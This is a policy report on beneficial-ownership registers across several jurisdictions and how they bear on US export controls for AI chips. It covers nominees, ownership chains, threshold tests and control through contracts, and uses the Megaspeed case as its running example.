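In Singapore, company officers and their service providers can see their own company's entry in the register of controllers, and law enforcement agencies can see it when they need it to enforce a law within their remit. Shareholders cannot see it unless they are also officers. ACRA's *Register of registrable controllers* lists the police's Commercial Affairs Department, the anti-corruption bureau and the tax authority among the agencies that can demand the company's private copy. The wording covers any agency that enforces a written law, so it should include Singapore Customs, which runs the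 country's export controls.

In Singapore, a company that fails to file on time faces a fine of up to S$25,000, and so does every officer in default, according to the copy of the Companies Act on LawPlayer. That maximum is a little under US$20,000, less than the average of about $34,000 that Megaspeed paid for each chip, by Bloomberg's customs figures. FATF's assessors found that sanctions did not yet deter, because Singapore had only just raised them, and that it enforced the rules on basic company data much more vigorously than those on beneficial owners.

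Deliberately filing false information is more serious than filing late. Singapore's Companies Act has a general offence of making false statements, which carries up to two years in prison. A knowingly false entry carries the same maximum in Hong Kong and Britain. Prosecutors must prove what the filer knew and find the filer in the country, so the threat of prison may not do much to deter an officer who lives in Shanghai.

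### Nominees and registered offices in Singapore

Every Singapore company needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore. Foreign owners often have no such person, so they hire a nominee. In *Balancing director accountability with sound corporate governance*, a letter written on ACRA's behalf, Chen defends the practice as a legitimate service and points out that the law requires the service provider to satisfy itself that the nominee is fit for the job.

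A registered director may know nothing about the company. The Independent Singapore's *2 women jailed for using 69-year-old woman as director of 108 companies* (2026) describes a provider that made an employee's mother-in-law the resident director of 108 companies in 2020, mostly for clients from China. Nobody told her when the companies were set up, what they did or how to reach the foreign directors, so an investigator who questioned her would have learned nothing about their business. Two of the companies received about US$540,000 from email fraud. In September 2026 a court sentenced the provider's director to three months and three weeks in prison, and the employee to two months.

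Singapore's Parliament tightened the rules in July 2024. Companies must now give ACRA the full details of their nominee arrangements, and ACRA makes public which directors and shareholders are nominees, as The Star's *Singapore lifts veil on nominee directors, shareholders* (2024) reported when the law passed. According to the accounting firm Kaizen CPA, nominee status appears on the business profile, the standard extract about a company. Existing companies had until 31 December 2025 to file. Only public agencies may see everything ACRA holds, according to EY's *Corporate secretarial update* (2024).

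In the earlier example, Ms A holds shares for Mr B. A stranger who gets the extract can now learn that Ms A is a nominee, but not that she acts for Mr B. Knowing she is a nominee is still useful to a chip seller, who can refuse to ship until the company explains whom she represents.

The nominee marking is less informative for directors than for shareholders. ACRA has advised that a director appointed to satisfy the residence rule would generally count as a nominee, so many ordinary foreign-owned companies will have one. A nominee shareholder is less common and deserves more questions. For both roles, an unmarked entry proves little, because the marking depends on the company's own filing. If Swiftdata's profile has no marking next to Tan's name, the company has declared no nominee arrangement, but one may still exist.

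The rules on registered offices have become looser. Since 1967, companies had had to keep the office open to the public for at least three hours each business day. In *Second Reading Opening Speech by Indranee Rajah, Second Minister for Finance*, Rajah (2025) proposed abolishing the minimum hours. Anyone entitled to inspect a company's records would instead give reasonable notice, and the company would have to make the records available for at least two hours on each relevant business day.

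The *Corporate and Accounting Laws (Amendment) Act 2025 (Commencement) Notification 2026* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2026) left the office-hours provisions out of the first batch of changes, which started on 6 May 2026. *Second Phase Of Corporate Law Amendments Takes Effect* (WongPartnership, 2026) lists the inspection of records among the changes that began on 20 October.

Before the reform, a reporter who visited a registered office several times during business hours and found nobody there had some sign of a breach. Now the office may be empty only because nobody has given the company notice. The office must still be an address where people can leave legal papers, so the reform does not excuse a company that registers at a stranger's premises, as the interior design firm says Swiftdata did. The reform also gives outsiders no new right to see the list of controllers.

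### Eight places compared

A compute company in South-East Asia may have a Singapore headquarters, a Malaysian subsidiary, a Hong Kong supplier and a BVI or Cayman shareholder. Megaspeed and the companies connected to it spanned all five jurisdictions. The table compares these jurisdictions' rules with those of Britain, the EU and the United States.

| Place | Can the public see shareholders? | Who keeps the ownership record? | Threshold | Who may search it? |
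|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, for a fee | ACRA and the company | More than 25% | Authorities |
| British Virgin Islands | Normally no | Registrar, since January 2025 | 10% or more | Authorities; the government announced limited wider access in 2025 |
| Cayman Islands | Normally no | The company's service provider, which reports to the government | 25% or more | Authorities; since February 2025, approved applicants |
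| Hong Kong | Yes, for a fee | The company only, since 2018 | More than 25% | Law enforcement officers |
| Malaysia | Yes, for a fee | Companies Commission, since April 2024 | 20% or more | Authorities |
| United Kingdom | Yes, free | Companies House, since 2016 | More than 25% | Anyone |
| European Union | Varies by country | A central register in each country | More than 25%; from July 2027, 25% or more | Authorities, regulated firms and people with a legitimate interest; some countries go further |
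| United States | Rarely | Treasury, for some foreign companies only | 25% or more, or substantial control | Authorities; banks with the customer's consent |

Small differences between the thresholds can determine whether a person must be reported. Among the jurisdictions in the table, a person with 15% of a company and no other influence over it would be reportable only in the BVI. A person with 22% would also be reportable in Malaysia.

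On paper, the BVI collects more about owners than Britain does, but outsiders can see little of it. A member of the public can get the names of a BVI company's directors but usually not its shareholders, so even the legal owner is usually hidden. Hong Kong makes shareholders public but has no central database of beneficial owners. An official who wants to identify them has to ask the company, which alerts it to the inquiry.

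### The United States nearly abandons its register

US states usually create companies without asking who owns them, and Congress debated for two decades how to stop criminals from hiding behind these companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in January 2021, required the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to build a register of beneficial owners, closed to the public. FinCEN began collecting the information in 2024. That March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant.

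A year later, in March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, and every American owner, from ownership reporting. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the exemption at more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report.

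The change is now permanent unless a court overturns it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) took effect three days later. FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn both rules and halt the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the suit does not change anyone's duties for now and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

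The remaining reporting rules cover few compute companies. A Delaware company that runs an AI data centre in Texas does not have to report its owners, even if a Chinese investor owns all of it. A Cayman company that registers to do business in Texas has to report its foreign owners but not its American ones. The rules do not apply to Tern, which has no American office, even though it uses American-designed chips. Megaspeed's accounts list a US subsidiary, which is also exempt if it was formed under state law.

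The Treasury's main argument is that millions of law-abiding small businesses no longer have the burden of filling in a form, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent maintained that national security would not suffer. GAO was not persuaded. It wrote that most states collect the names of officers, directors or managers, who may not be the owners, and that the Treasury had taken no steps to address the resulting gap. The Treasury rejected GAO's recommendation to address it.

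Open Ownership, which opposed the interim rule, gives some evidence that officials wanted the data. In a 2024 pilot, about 100 federal staff ran 1,700 searches within roughly six months, when less than a fifth of the expected companies had filed. The number of searches shows interest in the data, though not how often they found anything. Even so, that interest is hard to reconcile with the legal test for an exemption, which requires the Treasury to find that the information "would not be highly useful" to investigators. Open Ownership also warned that American citizens could now act as fronts for foreigners, and it expects FATF to mark the United States down again.

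### The EU court ruling of 2022

Europe, by contrast, opened ownership records to the public for a time. A 2018 directive required every EU country to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In Luxembourg, anyone could search the register online for free.

On 22 November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the part of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive that guaranteed the general public access to information on companies' beneficial owners in all cases. The ruling covered two cases from Luxembourg. One came from a company called Sovim, and the other concerned a businessman, identified only as WM, who said that publication would expose his family to a risk of kidnapping, blackmail and violence.

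The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion into private life. They objected to opening the register to everybody, because an unlimited number of people could then learn about someone's wealth and investments for reasons unrelated to crime, and could copy and keep the data. The EU had argued that "legitimate interest", the test in an earlier directive, was too hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access.

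The judgment accepted that journalists and campaign groups with a connection to anti-money-laundering work have a legitimate interest in knowing who owns a company, as do people who may do business with it. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, nevertheless closed their public portals within days, and some reporters lost access that the court had said they could have.

A directive adopted in 2024 lists groups presumed to have a legitimate interest, including journalists, academics, campaigners and possible business partners. A register normally has 12 working days to decide on an application. Countries had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. A possible business partner must state that it wants to avoid a link to money laundering, its underlying crimes or terrorist financing. A chip seller worried only about US export rules would have to fit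 that worry into one of these categories.

Litigation can also close a register to officials, even while the law establishing it remains in force. In Italy, companies that hold assets for clients challenged the national register in court and halted it. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy for blocking access even to law enforcement.

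### Should the public have access?

The case for closed registers starts with protecting company owners, most of whom are not criminals. An entry can reveal that a private person is rich, roughly how old they are and where they live. Kidnappers, fraudsters and violent former partners can use this information, and closing a register doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied. Singapore had a small example of such exposure in December 2024, when a new ACRA search page displayed people's full national identity numbers for several days before officials disabled the function. There is also a commercial argument, since an investor may not want competitors to know that it is backing a new data centre company.

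Advocates of openness reply that a register can withhold the dangerous details. Britain publishes an owner's name, nationality, month and year of birth and type of control, but not the home address, and lets people at serious risk apply for protection. Advocates also argue that with more readers, false entries are more likely to be noticed. A closed register is of little use to an investigator who doesn't yet know which company to ask about. A journalist who can search an open register by a person's name may find companies the police don't know about.

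The EU court considered the point about protection and found that optional exemptions did not make general public access proportionate. The ruling concerns European fundamental rights and doesn't bind Britain or Singapore, but it has had an influence outside Europe. Britain had pressed its overseas territories for years to adopt public registers. After the ruling, the territories moved towards access for people with a legitimate interest, the model Cayman now uses.

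The two sides need not disagree as much about giving chip sellers access to ownership records as they do about giving it to journalists. Telling Nvidia who owns its customer does not expose the owners to kidnapping, and Nvidia has to decide whether to sell before the goods leave. A register closed to the public but open to suppliers of controlled goods would meet most of the safety objections. None of the eight places offers access designed for export controls. The objections to offering it are that sellers would be handling private data about thousands of investors, and that a supplier could use the information in its own negotiations.

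### What three outsiders could obtain

Suppose an American export-control officer, a chip seller and a journalist each want to know who is behind a new customer.

**In Britain** all three can find the declared owner in a few minutes, free of charge, without telling anyone.

**In Singapore and Malaysia**, the seller and the journalist can get shareholders and directors but not the declared beneficial owners. According to Kyckr's guide, Singapore's shareholder data is in practice restricted to residents, because the portal requires a Singapore login. Outsiders can use a local contact or a data vendor such as Kyckr itself. The officer needs a local agency to search the closed database of beneficial owners, and that agency must be acting under local law. A suspected breach of American rules isn't automatically a breach of Singapore's, but a false customs declaration in Singapore is, so the police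 there can investigate it.

**In Hong Kong**, the seller and the journalist can again see who a company's shareholders are. The officer is worse off than in Singapore, because Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in August 2020. The suspension matters for companies such as VFO, Alice Huang's Hong Kong business, because only the local authorities can demand to see its register of controllers, although its shareholder is public.

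Public extracts in **the BVI and Cayman** list a company's directors and registered address. A journalist can apply to Cayman for ownership details if the story concerns money laundering or a related crime, and so can a seller about to do business with the company. The BVI announced a similar but narrower plan in 2025. The local authorities in both places hold the owners' names, and an officer can ask them for this information.

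**In the EU**, the journalist and the seller can apply separately in each country under the legitimate-interest rules described above. The officer would normally go through a national authority.

**In the United States**, the seller and the journalist get nothing from FinCEN and can see only what a state publishes. The American officer can ask FinCEN directly, but it may have no record of who owns a company formed in Delaware. A Malaysian or Singaporean officer who wanted to identify the owner of an American supplier would need a US federal agency to make the request, and would often find that FinCEN has no ownership record.

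Unlike the other two, the seller can refuse to deliver until the customer supplies an ownership chart, passports and bank references, wherever the customer is registered. These documents may be false, and the seller cannot check them against a closed register.

### How long a request takes

Evidence on how quickly investigators can get ownership information is patchy, and the best figures come from very different channels. In a 2016 arrangement, the BVI and Cayman promised to give British law enforcement agencies this information within 24 hours, or within one hour in urgent cases. Actual response times may differ. The arrangement covers only British agencies, so an American officer has to request the information another way.

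Formal legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry asks another's for evidence that a court can use, is far slower. A review panel appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Those requests were often for emails and similar records, and a name from a register should be easier to supply. In its 2026 evaluation of Singapore, which covers all kinds of cooperation, FATF found the country's help generally effective but said that "there can be delays" and that Singapore could make more use of formal channels.

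Police and customs officers can also telephone one another, which is often the quickest way to get a name, though it does not always produce evidence that can be used at trial. The joint visit to Megaspeed by BIS agents and Singaporean officers in June 2025 suggests that the two governments had this kind of working relationship. Speed mattered in that case because a formal request sent when the first large deliveries arrived in June 2024, and answered in ten months, would have produced a name in about April 2025, when the buying was almost over.

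## How can someone control a provider without appearing as its owner?

An ownership register helps only if it names the person who controls the company, and registers mostly record shares and votes. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, counted 14.2 million declared interests in British companies and similar entities. Shareholdings, voting rights and rights to appoint the board made up more than 95% of them, and "other influence or control" only 4.2%. That figure is low partly because many small businesses really are run by their shareholders. But someone with few or no shares can still decide where a compute provider's chips go and who uses them.

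### Nominees and powers of attorney

In the earlier example, Ms A could try to sell the company or keep its dividends, so Mr B, the owner behind her, needs a way to take back control. A common one is a power of attorney, a document that lets him sign on the company's behalf. He can then operate its bank account and approve its contracts without being a director or shareholder.

A truthful nominee declaration would still identify the person behind the nominee to the authorities. Without one, the best evidence is in private files, such as the bank's list of people who can move money. Britain's public register doesn't distinguish nominees from other directors and shareholders, according to the government guidance page *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*.

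For *Signatures for Sale* (2022), Nielson and Sharman tested how readily firms that set up companies offer nominees. Their team posed as clients, made 20,079 email contacts and got 3,373 replies from firms willing to do business. None of the emails asked for a nominee, but Nielson and Sharman counted 473 offers of one, or 14% of the willing replies. Because 75 of those offers came from firms that turned the client away, the rate among willing firms was nearer 12%.

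Singapore had the highest rate of nominee offers among places with at least ten replies, at 43 out of 60 (72%). The count includes offers of the resident director that Singapore law requires, so the share of replies that offered to hide an owner may be lower. Clients who demanded secrecy were no more likely to get an offer than clients who didn't, which suggests that nominees are a routine product.

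In 287 of the 398 offers, the firm also asked for the owner's photo identification. Police could probably get the owner's name from those firms, though the public could not. In the other 111 cases, the firm might have no name to give. The experiment measured offers, and it can't show how often authorities detect undeclared nominees, because nobody knows how many there are.

The arrangement is harder to detect when it crosses borders. One Hong Kong firm suggested getting round the local ownership rules by holding the Hong Kong company through a second company in the British Virgin Islands.

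### Chains of companies and trusts

Suppose a Singapore provider belongs to a Malaysian company, which belongs to a BVI company, which belongs to Mr B. Singapore's list of shareholders shows only the Malaysian company. A beneficial-ownership declaration should name Mr B, but if it leaves out the companies in between, an official will have trouble checking it.

Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* compares how countries deal with chains of ownership. Armenia makes a company declare every link up to the owner, including foreign ones. That would show the whole chain, but the registrar would struggle to verify the foreign part. South African companies declare their beneficial owners and any company through which those owners directly hold the shares. This would reveal Mr B and the Malaysian company, but not the BVI one. In Britain a company can name another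 British company as its owner, and the reader has to look up that company's own entry. This works as long as the chain stays in Britain. Governments could also link their shareholder registers, but they don't yet share those records across borders on a large scale.

A shareholder list can miss a company's foreign beneficial owners. In Estonian data, Open Ownership's *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency* found 26,853 entities, about 9% of those it examined, that had only Estonian shareholders on record but at least one foreign beneficial owner.

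Long ownership chains are unusual. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, studied British companies in 2020 and found that 74% had at most one company between them and their owner. Only 5% had more than five layers. Two companies had 23 layers, and the researchers checked the filings of one and found wrong and contradictory information. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but a registrar with few inspectors could reasonably start with the longest chains.

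An ownership chain can also end in a trust. A settlor hands assets to a trustee, who holds them for beneficiaries. If the assets are shares in a provider, the shareholder list shows the trustee, often a professional firm. In a discretionary trust, the trustee chooses who benefits, so it may be years before anyone has a fixed claim on the shares.

A disclosure rule for trusts therefore has to cover everyone with a role in the trust. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require the names of the settlors, trustees, beneficiaries and any protector, a person who supervises the trustee. For a discretionary trust, it also covers the people the trustee could choose to benefit. Many countries require much less. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* notes that trust registers are less common than company registers, and that FATF's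 standard doesn't require trust registers.

British property records suggest how large such gaps can be. *Trusts and gaps in property ownership data* reports that 109,000 of the 152,000 properties in England and Wales held through overseas companies have no published information about their real owners. For 54,000, even law enforcement agencies don't know who the owners are.

### The arithmetic of a 25% threshold

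Suppose a person holds 60% of company A, and A holds 40% of provider B. Multiplying the two stakes gives the person's share of B's profits:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%

Suppose a person owns 60% of A, and A owns 40% of B. If B pays a dividend of $100 million and A passes on everything it receives, the person gets $24 million. That 24% share is below a 25% threshold. The person's voting power doesn't shrink in the same way, because a 60% owner can normally choose A's directors, who cast all of A's votes in B. If B's other shareholders are small and only 75% of all votes are cast, A has 53% of those cast. A wins any simple majority vote when turnout is below 80%.

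EU law has not settled how to count such a stake. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three tests was right, and the question is still under review. The multiplication test is the calculation above. The "rolling" test follows the chain upwards through every stake above 25%. The "dominancy" test identifies anyone who holds more than half of a company that itself holds more than 25% of the provider.

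New EU rules apply from 10 July 2027. The law firm William Fry attributes them partly to member states' inconsistent ways of calculating indirect ownership. The regulation keeps the method of multiplying the stakes along a chain, with a threshold of 25% or more, and adds a rule for chains that combine ownership with control. Under this rule, anyone who controls a company with a stake of at least 25% in the provider will count as a beneficial owner. The person in the example controls A, which has 40% of B, so the new rule covers them.

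The table applies each test to four structures. It assumes that the person has no influence apart from the shares.

| Stake in A | A's stake in B | Product | Multiplication | Rolling | Dominancy | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24% | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| 50% | 49% | 24.5% | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
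| 30% | 90% | 27% | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| 60% | 24% | 14.4% | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The rolling test catches the most people, but some of them have only a small stake. Someone who owns 26% of a company that owns 26% of the provider would be reportable, despite having a claim on less than 7% of the provider's profits.

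Owners can also stay below a threshold by splitting the shares. If four people hold exactly 25% each, none of them meets a test of "more than 25%". Five people might also hold 20% each and take orders from a sixth. The shareholder list would show five names, while the ownership register might show only a senior manager. The EU regulation counts the votes of people acting together, but somebody has to find out that they are acting together. A 15% threshold would put all five names in the register but still not reveal the sixth person.

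The Tax Justice Network wants no ownership threshold, which is the rule in Argentina. According to Jofre and Knobel, it argues that a company must trace every holding anyway to learn whether someone's direct and indirect stakes add up to 25%. Critics reply that registries and banks would have to identify and verify many more people. The tracing argument is a good answer to companies that complain about the burden, but it doesn't address the extra work for registries. The EU regulation takes a middle course by letting the Commission set a lower threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for types of company with a high risk of money laundering.

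### Control through contracts

A company can transfer its profits by contract without changing its shareholders. Typically, provider B pays company C a "service fee" equal to nearly everything it earns, and B's shareholders give C their votes and an option to buy their shares. Accountants call B a variable interest entity, and C includes it in its group accounts. If C publishes those accounts, the arrangement is visible there, but it doesn't appear in B's shareholder list. Under the EU regulation, a right to 25% or more of the profits counts as an ownership interest, so a truthful filing would have to disclose who is entitled to B's profits under the contract.

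A lender's power over a provider comes from the loan agreement. If the chips are security for the loan, the lender can usually seize them after a default, and the agreement may also restrict what the provider does before then. A public register of security interests can reveal the lender, as Malaysian records did with Apex, but it usually doesn't show everything the lender can veto.

A customer that pays in advance and uses nearly all the capacity may have as much influence as a lender, since the provider would probably fail without that customer. Shareholder lists and ownership registers don't record who lends to a company or buys from it. International accounting standards require listed companies to disclose when one customer supplies 10% or more of revenue, but not to name the customer. For a private provider, an investigator needs the contract, the invoices and the records of who logs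 in.

Even a truthful ownership filing may not tell an export-control officer who is in charge. Suppose C is a listed company with thousands of shareholders, none holding more than 5%. C may direct everything B does, but no individual controls C, so B's filing could correctly name only a senior manager and omit C, the company the officer wants to know about. From July 2027 the EU regulation will also require a description of the companies in an ownership and control structure, which should help as long as B admits that C is one of them.

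### Testing for control instead of shares

US arms export rules define ownership and control separately. *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), treats a firm as foreign-owned if foreigners hold more than 50% of its voting securities. The firm is under foreign control if foreigners can direct its general policies or daily operations, which the rule presumes once they hold 25%. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, used in reviews of foreign investment, has a broader definition that covers power over important matters through a dominant minority stake, a contract or an informal arrangement, "whether or not exercised".

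Suppose Ms A owns all of provider B, and customer C has paid $1 billion in advance for 95% of B's capacity. A share test is quick to apply and would show that Ms A holds 100% of B and C holds nothing. The share test BIS uses for export controls, which has a 50% threshold, would give the same result.

To apply a control test, an official has to read the contract and find out how B works in practice. The official needs to know who chose the directors, whether B can refuse when C wants the chips moved to another building, whether B can sell the remaining 5% of capacity to C's competitor, and who keeps the money left over at the end of the contract. Some of the answers may exist only in emails or in people's memories, and they can change without anyone filing a form. According to Jofre and Knobel, the Tax Justice Network considers such assessments often impractical without a company's internal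 documents.

Britain's ownership rules include a test of "significant influence or control", which leaves much to judgement. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new PSC regime for companies* lists lenders, suppliers and customers among the roles that the original guidance normally treats as exceptions to the test. Sovereign Group's *UK PSC Rules Explained* describes a similar exception for lenders and commercial counterparties in more recent draft guidance. The exception does not cover a lender or customer whose role goes well beyond the usual one. *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies* tells companies to consider the facts of each case. The government published a revised version in March 2026, according to SMB's *The Department of Business and Trade issues updated guidance* (2026).

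Under this approach, C probably doesn't control B if it only buys computing power, even 95% of B's capacity, but it probably does if it also picks B's directors and approves B's other customers. Competent lawyers could disagree about cases in between, so an honest provider may not know what to report, and a dishonest one has an excuse to report nothing. A share test avoids these disputes, but a careful owner can plan around it.

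### How accurate are the registers?

Jofre and Knobel found that 1.2 million of the 6.1 million active entities on the British register (20%) listed no individual owner in June 2024, before identity checks became compulsory. Most of those had no ownership record at all. A company may lawfully have no one above the ownership threshold, and Britain doesn't require it to name a manager instead, so the 20% is not an error rate.

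Other entries are plainly wrong or need explaining. One company reported 41 owners, each with 25% to 50% of the votes, which would add up to more than 1,000%. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to an agent that sells ready-made companies. Simple software could flag both cases.

Estonia allows a stricter check because its shareholder and ownership registers use the same personal identifiers. Open Ownership compared the two in February 2026 and found 15,849 people who held more than 25% of a company but were missing from the ownership data, about 7% of all individual shareholders. Some may have broken the law, while others may have been exempt or not yet due to file. In Zambia, only an estimated 38% to 44% of companies had filed ownership information.

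Comparing the two registers can miss a hidden owner. If Ms A is listed as shareholder in one and as beneficial owner in the other, the registers agree even though Mr B, the real owner, appears in neither. A high match rate therefore shows that companies file consistently, but not that the people named are the real owners.

Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tested whether software could find people like Mr B from the paperwork around them. Bingham took five large leaks of offshore records, covering 814,344 companies and other entities, and hid 84,172 known links between owners and their companies. The software then used the remaining records, such as shared addresses and agents, to try to tell the true owner from a similar decoy. For owners with no other connections in the data, about a fifth of the cases, it did exactly as well as a coin toss. For owners with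 more than 40 other connections, it was right about 95% of the time, but only 176 of the links were in that group.

Bingham also proved mathematically that no program of this kind could beat the coin toss for the unconnected owners, because the records contain nothing to tell them apart. Names might help, but 94.6% of these owners had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data. The firms that set up offshore companies are much easier to find. The busiest 1% of these firms accounted for almost 63% of the incorporation links, so an investigator may learn more by starting with a firm's files than by guessing at the owner.

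All this research leaves out the places most important to the chip trade. Researchers who met in February 2026 heard that the evidence was narrow and Eurocentric, according to Open Ownership's *Research Symposium Synthesis Report*. They reported trouble getting data even inside Europe, where Hungary and Ireland had turned down requests from Transparency International. A study like the Estonian one would be possible in Singapore if ACRA compared its two databases.

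### Ordinary finance and concealment

Nielson and Sharman, who wrote about the abuse of nominee arrangements, think most are probably legal and innocuous. For example, an investor may appoint a nominee director to watch over a company it has funded, as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development does. Stockbrokers also hold shares in their own names for thousands of clients.

Large, well-known companies also use offshore parents and profit contracts. GDS, a Chinese data centre group listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Alibaba both have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. China restricts foreign ownership of some internet and telecoms businesses, so both groups have used variable interest entities to bring in foreign investors. They describe the contracts, the structure and its risks in their public annual reports. A complicated offshore structure can therefore be fairly open,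 though two examples don't show how common such structures are among cloud and data centre groups.

Borrowing against chips is also normal for a young provider, because the chips may be its only valuable asset. The useful signs of hidden control are in the terms of an arrangement and in whether the parties will explain it.

| Arrangement | Looks like ordinary finance | Looks more like concealment |
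|---|---|---|
| Nominee | Declared, and the company tells its bank and suppliers whom the nominee represents | Undeclared, and the nominee knows little about the business |
| Power of attorney | Covers a particular transaction | Gives general powers to someone with no post at the company |
| Offshore parent | Appears in published group accounts | Takes over shortly before a compliance check, with no business reason given |
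| Secured loan | Lender takes control only after a default, and its rights end on repayment | Lender chooses directors or moves chips while payments are up to date |
| Large customer | Pays a market price, and the provider can sell spare capacity to others | Pays for the hardware, approves other customers and takes the remaining profit |

Any one sign can have an innocent explanation. A nominee director, for instance, may be badly informed only because the agent is careless. But a chip seller who sees several together has good reason to ask for the contracts before shipping.

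The agreement between Apex and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary may or may not have given Apex control of the subsidiary. That depends on whether Apex could choose the directors or decide where the chips went, which the published documents don't show.

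## When do US export controls follow the owner instead of the location?

BIS can't read every loan agreement and service contract in the chip trade, so most of its rules depend on facts that are easier to establish: where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, whether the company is on a list, and who holds its shares. These tests can give different results for the same buyer. None of them stopped Aivres, the California subsidiary of the listed Chinese group Inspur, from buying the chips it sold to Megaspeed.

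### How US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to all goods in the United States and all goods that leave it. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. Another company may then build the chips into servers in Asia and deliver the servers to Malaysia without the goods ever entering the United States.

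The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to items made abroad directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The item or its buyer must also meet further conditions. Nearly all makers of advanced chips use American design software and manufacturing equipment, so their products usually meet the technology condition.

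The rule's further conditions differ by version. The advanced computing version depends on the product and applies worldwide to chips above a set performance level. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a covered chip stays under the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server. If a Malaysian company assembles a server from Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips and sells it to an Indonesian company, US rules still apply to the sale.

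Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) traces them to 2020, when the first Trump administration added a version for named companies. Until then, the rule had covered sensitive products going to particular destinations. The new version applies to almost any product made with certain US technology, even if foreign companies design, make and sell it entirely abroad. BIS marks these companies with a footnote on the Entity List.

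Goods under the EAR need a licence only in some cases. An ordinary laptop can go to most buyers without one, but an advanced AI chip may need one because of its destination or buyer.

### The headquarters test

The October 2022 chip controls depended mainly on destination, so a Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, added a headquarters test. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

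Under this test, a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba needs a licence for advanced computing items, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft doesn't. The requirement applies even if BIS doesn't suspect the Alibaba subsidiary of anything. It doesn't cover ordinary office computers, which the subsidiary can buy freely.

For about a year, companies were unsure whether BIS still enforced the headquarters test. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so a company reading the regulations could conclude that the headquarters test for those chips had lapsed too.

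BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It wrote that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied, even when the buyer was outside China. The non-enforcement policy covered only the newer requirements based on destination.

Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that BIS published the guidance after an anonymous paper about the loophole circulated in Washington. Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official who later criticised the Megaspeed listing, said Chinese companies had very likely bought Blackwell chips "at scale" through foreign subsidiaries. An unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands had been exported. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg,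 reports that Trump administration officials disputed that the loophole had ever existed.

The officials have the better legal argument, because announcing that one rule won't be enforced doesn't repeal an older one. McGuire's point is about what companies did in the meantime, and there is little evidence about that. Nvidia said the guidance didn't affect it because a letter from the Commerce Department separately required it to get licences for such sales. That makes large direct sales by Nvidia less likely. Resellers may have behaved differently, because a letter to Nvidia would not by itself bind a server maker that had already bought its chips.

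The guidance also stated that, until further notice, it did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Any Chinese subsidiary that bought chips during the confusion and ran such a data centre could therefore keep using them.

A November 2026 BIS rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted remote access to chips. BIS also explained the scope of the headquarters test, which requires a licence when chips are "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports BIS's position that these words have always covered a Chinese company that buys the chips directly or indirectly, receives them, or remotely uses most of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that this reading turns rentals that companies had thought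 lawful into violations going back to 2023.

The part about buyers could matter in the Megaspeed case because Apex's ultimate parent, Alibaba, has its headquarters in Hangzhou. If Apex was the real buyer of the chips, the sales needed a licence even if Megaspeed was wholly Singaporean. The rental terms in Apex's contract with Megaspeed suggest that it wasn't buying the chips, but the size of its deposit suggests that it was, so a court might have to decide.

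### Where is a company headquartered?

A headquarters is harder to disguise than a place of incorporation. A rule based on incorporation would treat Alibaba as a Cayman Islands company, but the headquarters test treats it as Chinese because its managers and main offices are in China.

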